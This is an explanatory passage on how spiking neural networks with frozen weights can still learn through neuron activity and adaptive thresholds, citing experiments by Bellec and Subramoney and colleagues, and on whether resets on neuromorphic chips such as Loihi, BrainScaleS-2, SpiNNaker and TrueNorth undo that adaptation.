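A simple system can learn by computing each new estimate as 0.5 times the old estimate plus 0.5 times the correct answer. If the estimate starts at 0 and the correct answer is always 8, it goes to 4, 6 and then 7. The two factors of 0.5 never change, so they correspond to frozen weights. The estimate is a state, like a neuron's potential, and it holds what the system has learned. A recurrent network, in which neurons feed back into each other, can do much more elaborate calculations of this type.

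Bellec, Salaj and colleagues (2018), in *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons*, trained a spiking network to learn unfamiliar mathematical functions. It had 300 neurons, 120 of which had thresholds that rose after each spike and then fell back. Each function had 40 randomly chosen parameters and turned two input numbers into one output number. Every 20 ms, the network received a new pair of inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the new pair.

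Training used two loops. In the inner loop, the network worked through 500 examples of one function with its weights fixed. In the outer loop, backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the prediction errors across ten functions at a time, with the aim of making the network good at learning any function of this type. Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues' meta-learning for Loihi had a similar outer loop, but their network still changed its weights when it learned a new class.

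After the outer loop ended, Bellec and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new functions. It usually produced a good approximation after 5 to 20 examples, or 100 to 400 ms. It predicted more accurately than the best linear fit to all 500 examples, and needed far fewer examples than a conventional network trained on the same function with backpropagation. This last comparison somewhat favours the spiking network, because it had already been trained on thousands of similar functions.

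To see what the network had learned, they paused it after a few examples and tested it on many possible inputs, without letting the tests alter its state. The predicted curve moved closer to the correct function as the network saw more examples. Since the weights were the same each time, the difference had to be in the neurons' activity and thresholds.

A network with fixed weights can also learn from rewards instead of correct answers. In a second experiment, a network of 400 neurons, again with fixed weights, steered a simulated agent towards a hidden goal at the edge of a circular arena. After finding the goal once, the agent took shorter paths back to it.

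Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to movement in *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*. They trained a network to predict the joint angles of a simulated two-part arm. The lengths and masses of the parts changed in every test, but the network received only the motor commands and the true angles, delayed by 100 ms. It adapted its predictions to a new arm within about 600 ms.

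Bellec and colleagues, like Subramoney and colleagues, ran these experiments in software on conventional computers. But the inner loop needs no learning circuit, so in principle it could run on a chip that has none. Bellec and colleagues name TrueNorth and Loihi among the chips that might benefit, and present the method as an alternative for hardware that can't easily run backpropagation. Moving such a network to TrueNorth would still require fitting its weights to the crossbar and replacing the adapting thresholds, which Subramoney and colleagues call essential for the arm task.

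### What limits this kind of learning

The memory in an adapting threshold fades. The longest time constant in the function experiment was one second, so only about 5% of a threshold's increase would remain after three seconds without spikes. BrainScaleS-2 runs a thousand times faster, so the same decay would take about three milliseconds. A loop of spikes can last longer, but training has to produce one that stores the right information.

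The network also needs suitable training beforehand, because training on one fixed task does not favor developing a method for learning others. Even with the right training, the results can be narrow. Subramoney and colleagues trained a network to store three random patterns, complete them from fragments, and then delete one on command. It restored 97% of the bits correctly before the deletion and 78% afterwards, but it could handle these phases only in the order used in training.

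Prior training is a weaker safeguard for recurrent networks that already receive feedback about changing conditions, because offline training on such data would favour weights that let the network adapt, whether or not the engineer wanted that. Engineers can limit this adaptation by withholding correct answers and rewards during use. This would not work for the arm network, because its feedback is ordinary sensor readings that it also needs for its predictions.

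### Can a reset undo the changes?

Limits and resets contain these changes better for some stored quantities than for others.

| Quantity | Limit | Does it fade by itself? | What restores the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays and tags on Loihi | 6 bits and 8 bits | Only if the rule includes decay | Reloading the synapses |
| Short-term plasticity on BrainScaleS-2 | The range of the circuit | Yes | Waiting |
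| Adapted thresholds on Loihi | A limited step each time; no overall limit in the formula | No | Reloading the thresholds |
| Adaptation current on BrainScaleS-2 | The range of the circuit | Yes | Waiting |
| Potentials and circulating spikes on all four chips | The number and range of the neurons | Potentials usually do; a loop may not | Clearing all neurons and all spikes in transit |
| Wiring on BrainScaleS-2 and SpiNNaker | The number of synapses each neuron can have | No | Reloading the addresses or the synapse table |

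A full reload from a trusted file, with all activity cleared, should undo everything in the table, but a partial reset may not. Setting every potential to zero wouldn't undo rewiring, and a Loihi threshold that had fallen to 114 could stay there. Putting BrainScaleS-2's PPUs in reset wouldn't restore addresses that they had already changed. On SpiNNaker, a user can call sPyNNaker's run command several times without a reset in between, and the later runs can then start from the state the earlier ones left.

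Resets also limit only how long a change can last. Resetting the arm network once a day would stop it from carrying anything over to the next day, but it could still adapt to a new arm in 600 ms. Preventing that would require a reset several times a second, which would also erase the recent information its predictions depend on. The 16-chip TrueNorth board takes about 30 seconds to load, so it could not be fully reloaded that often.
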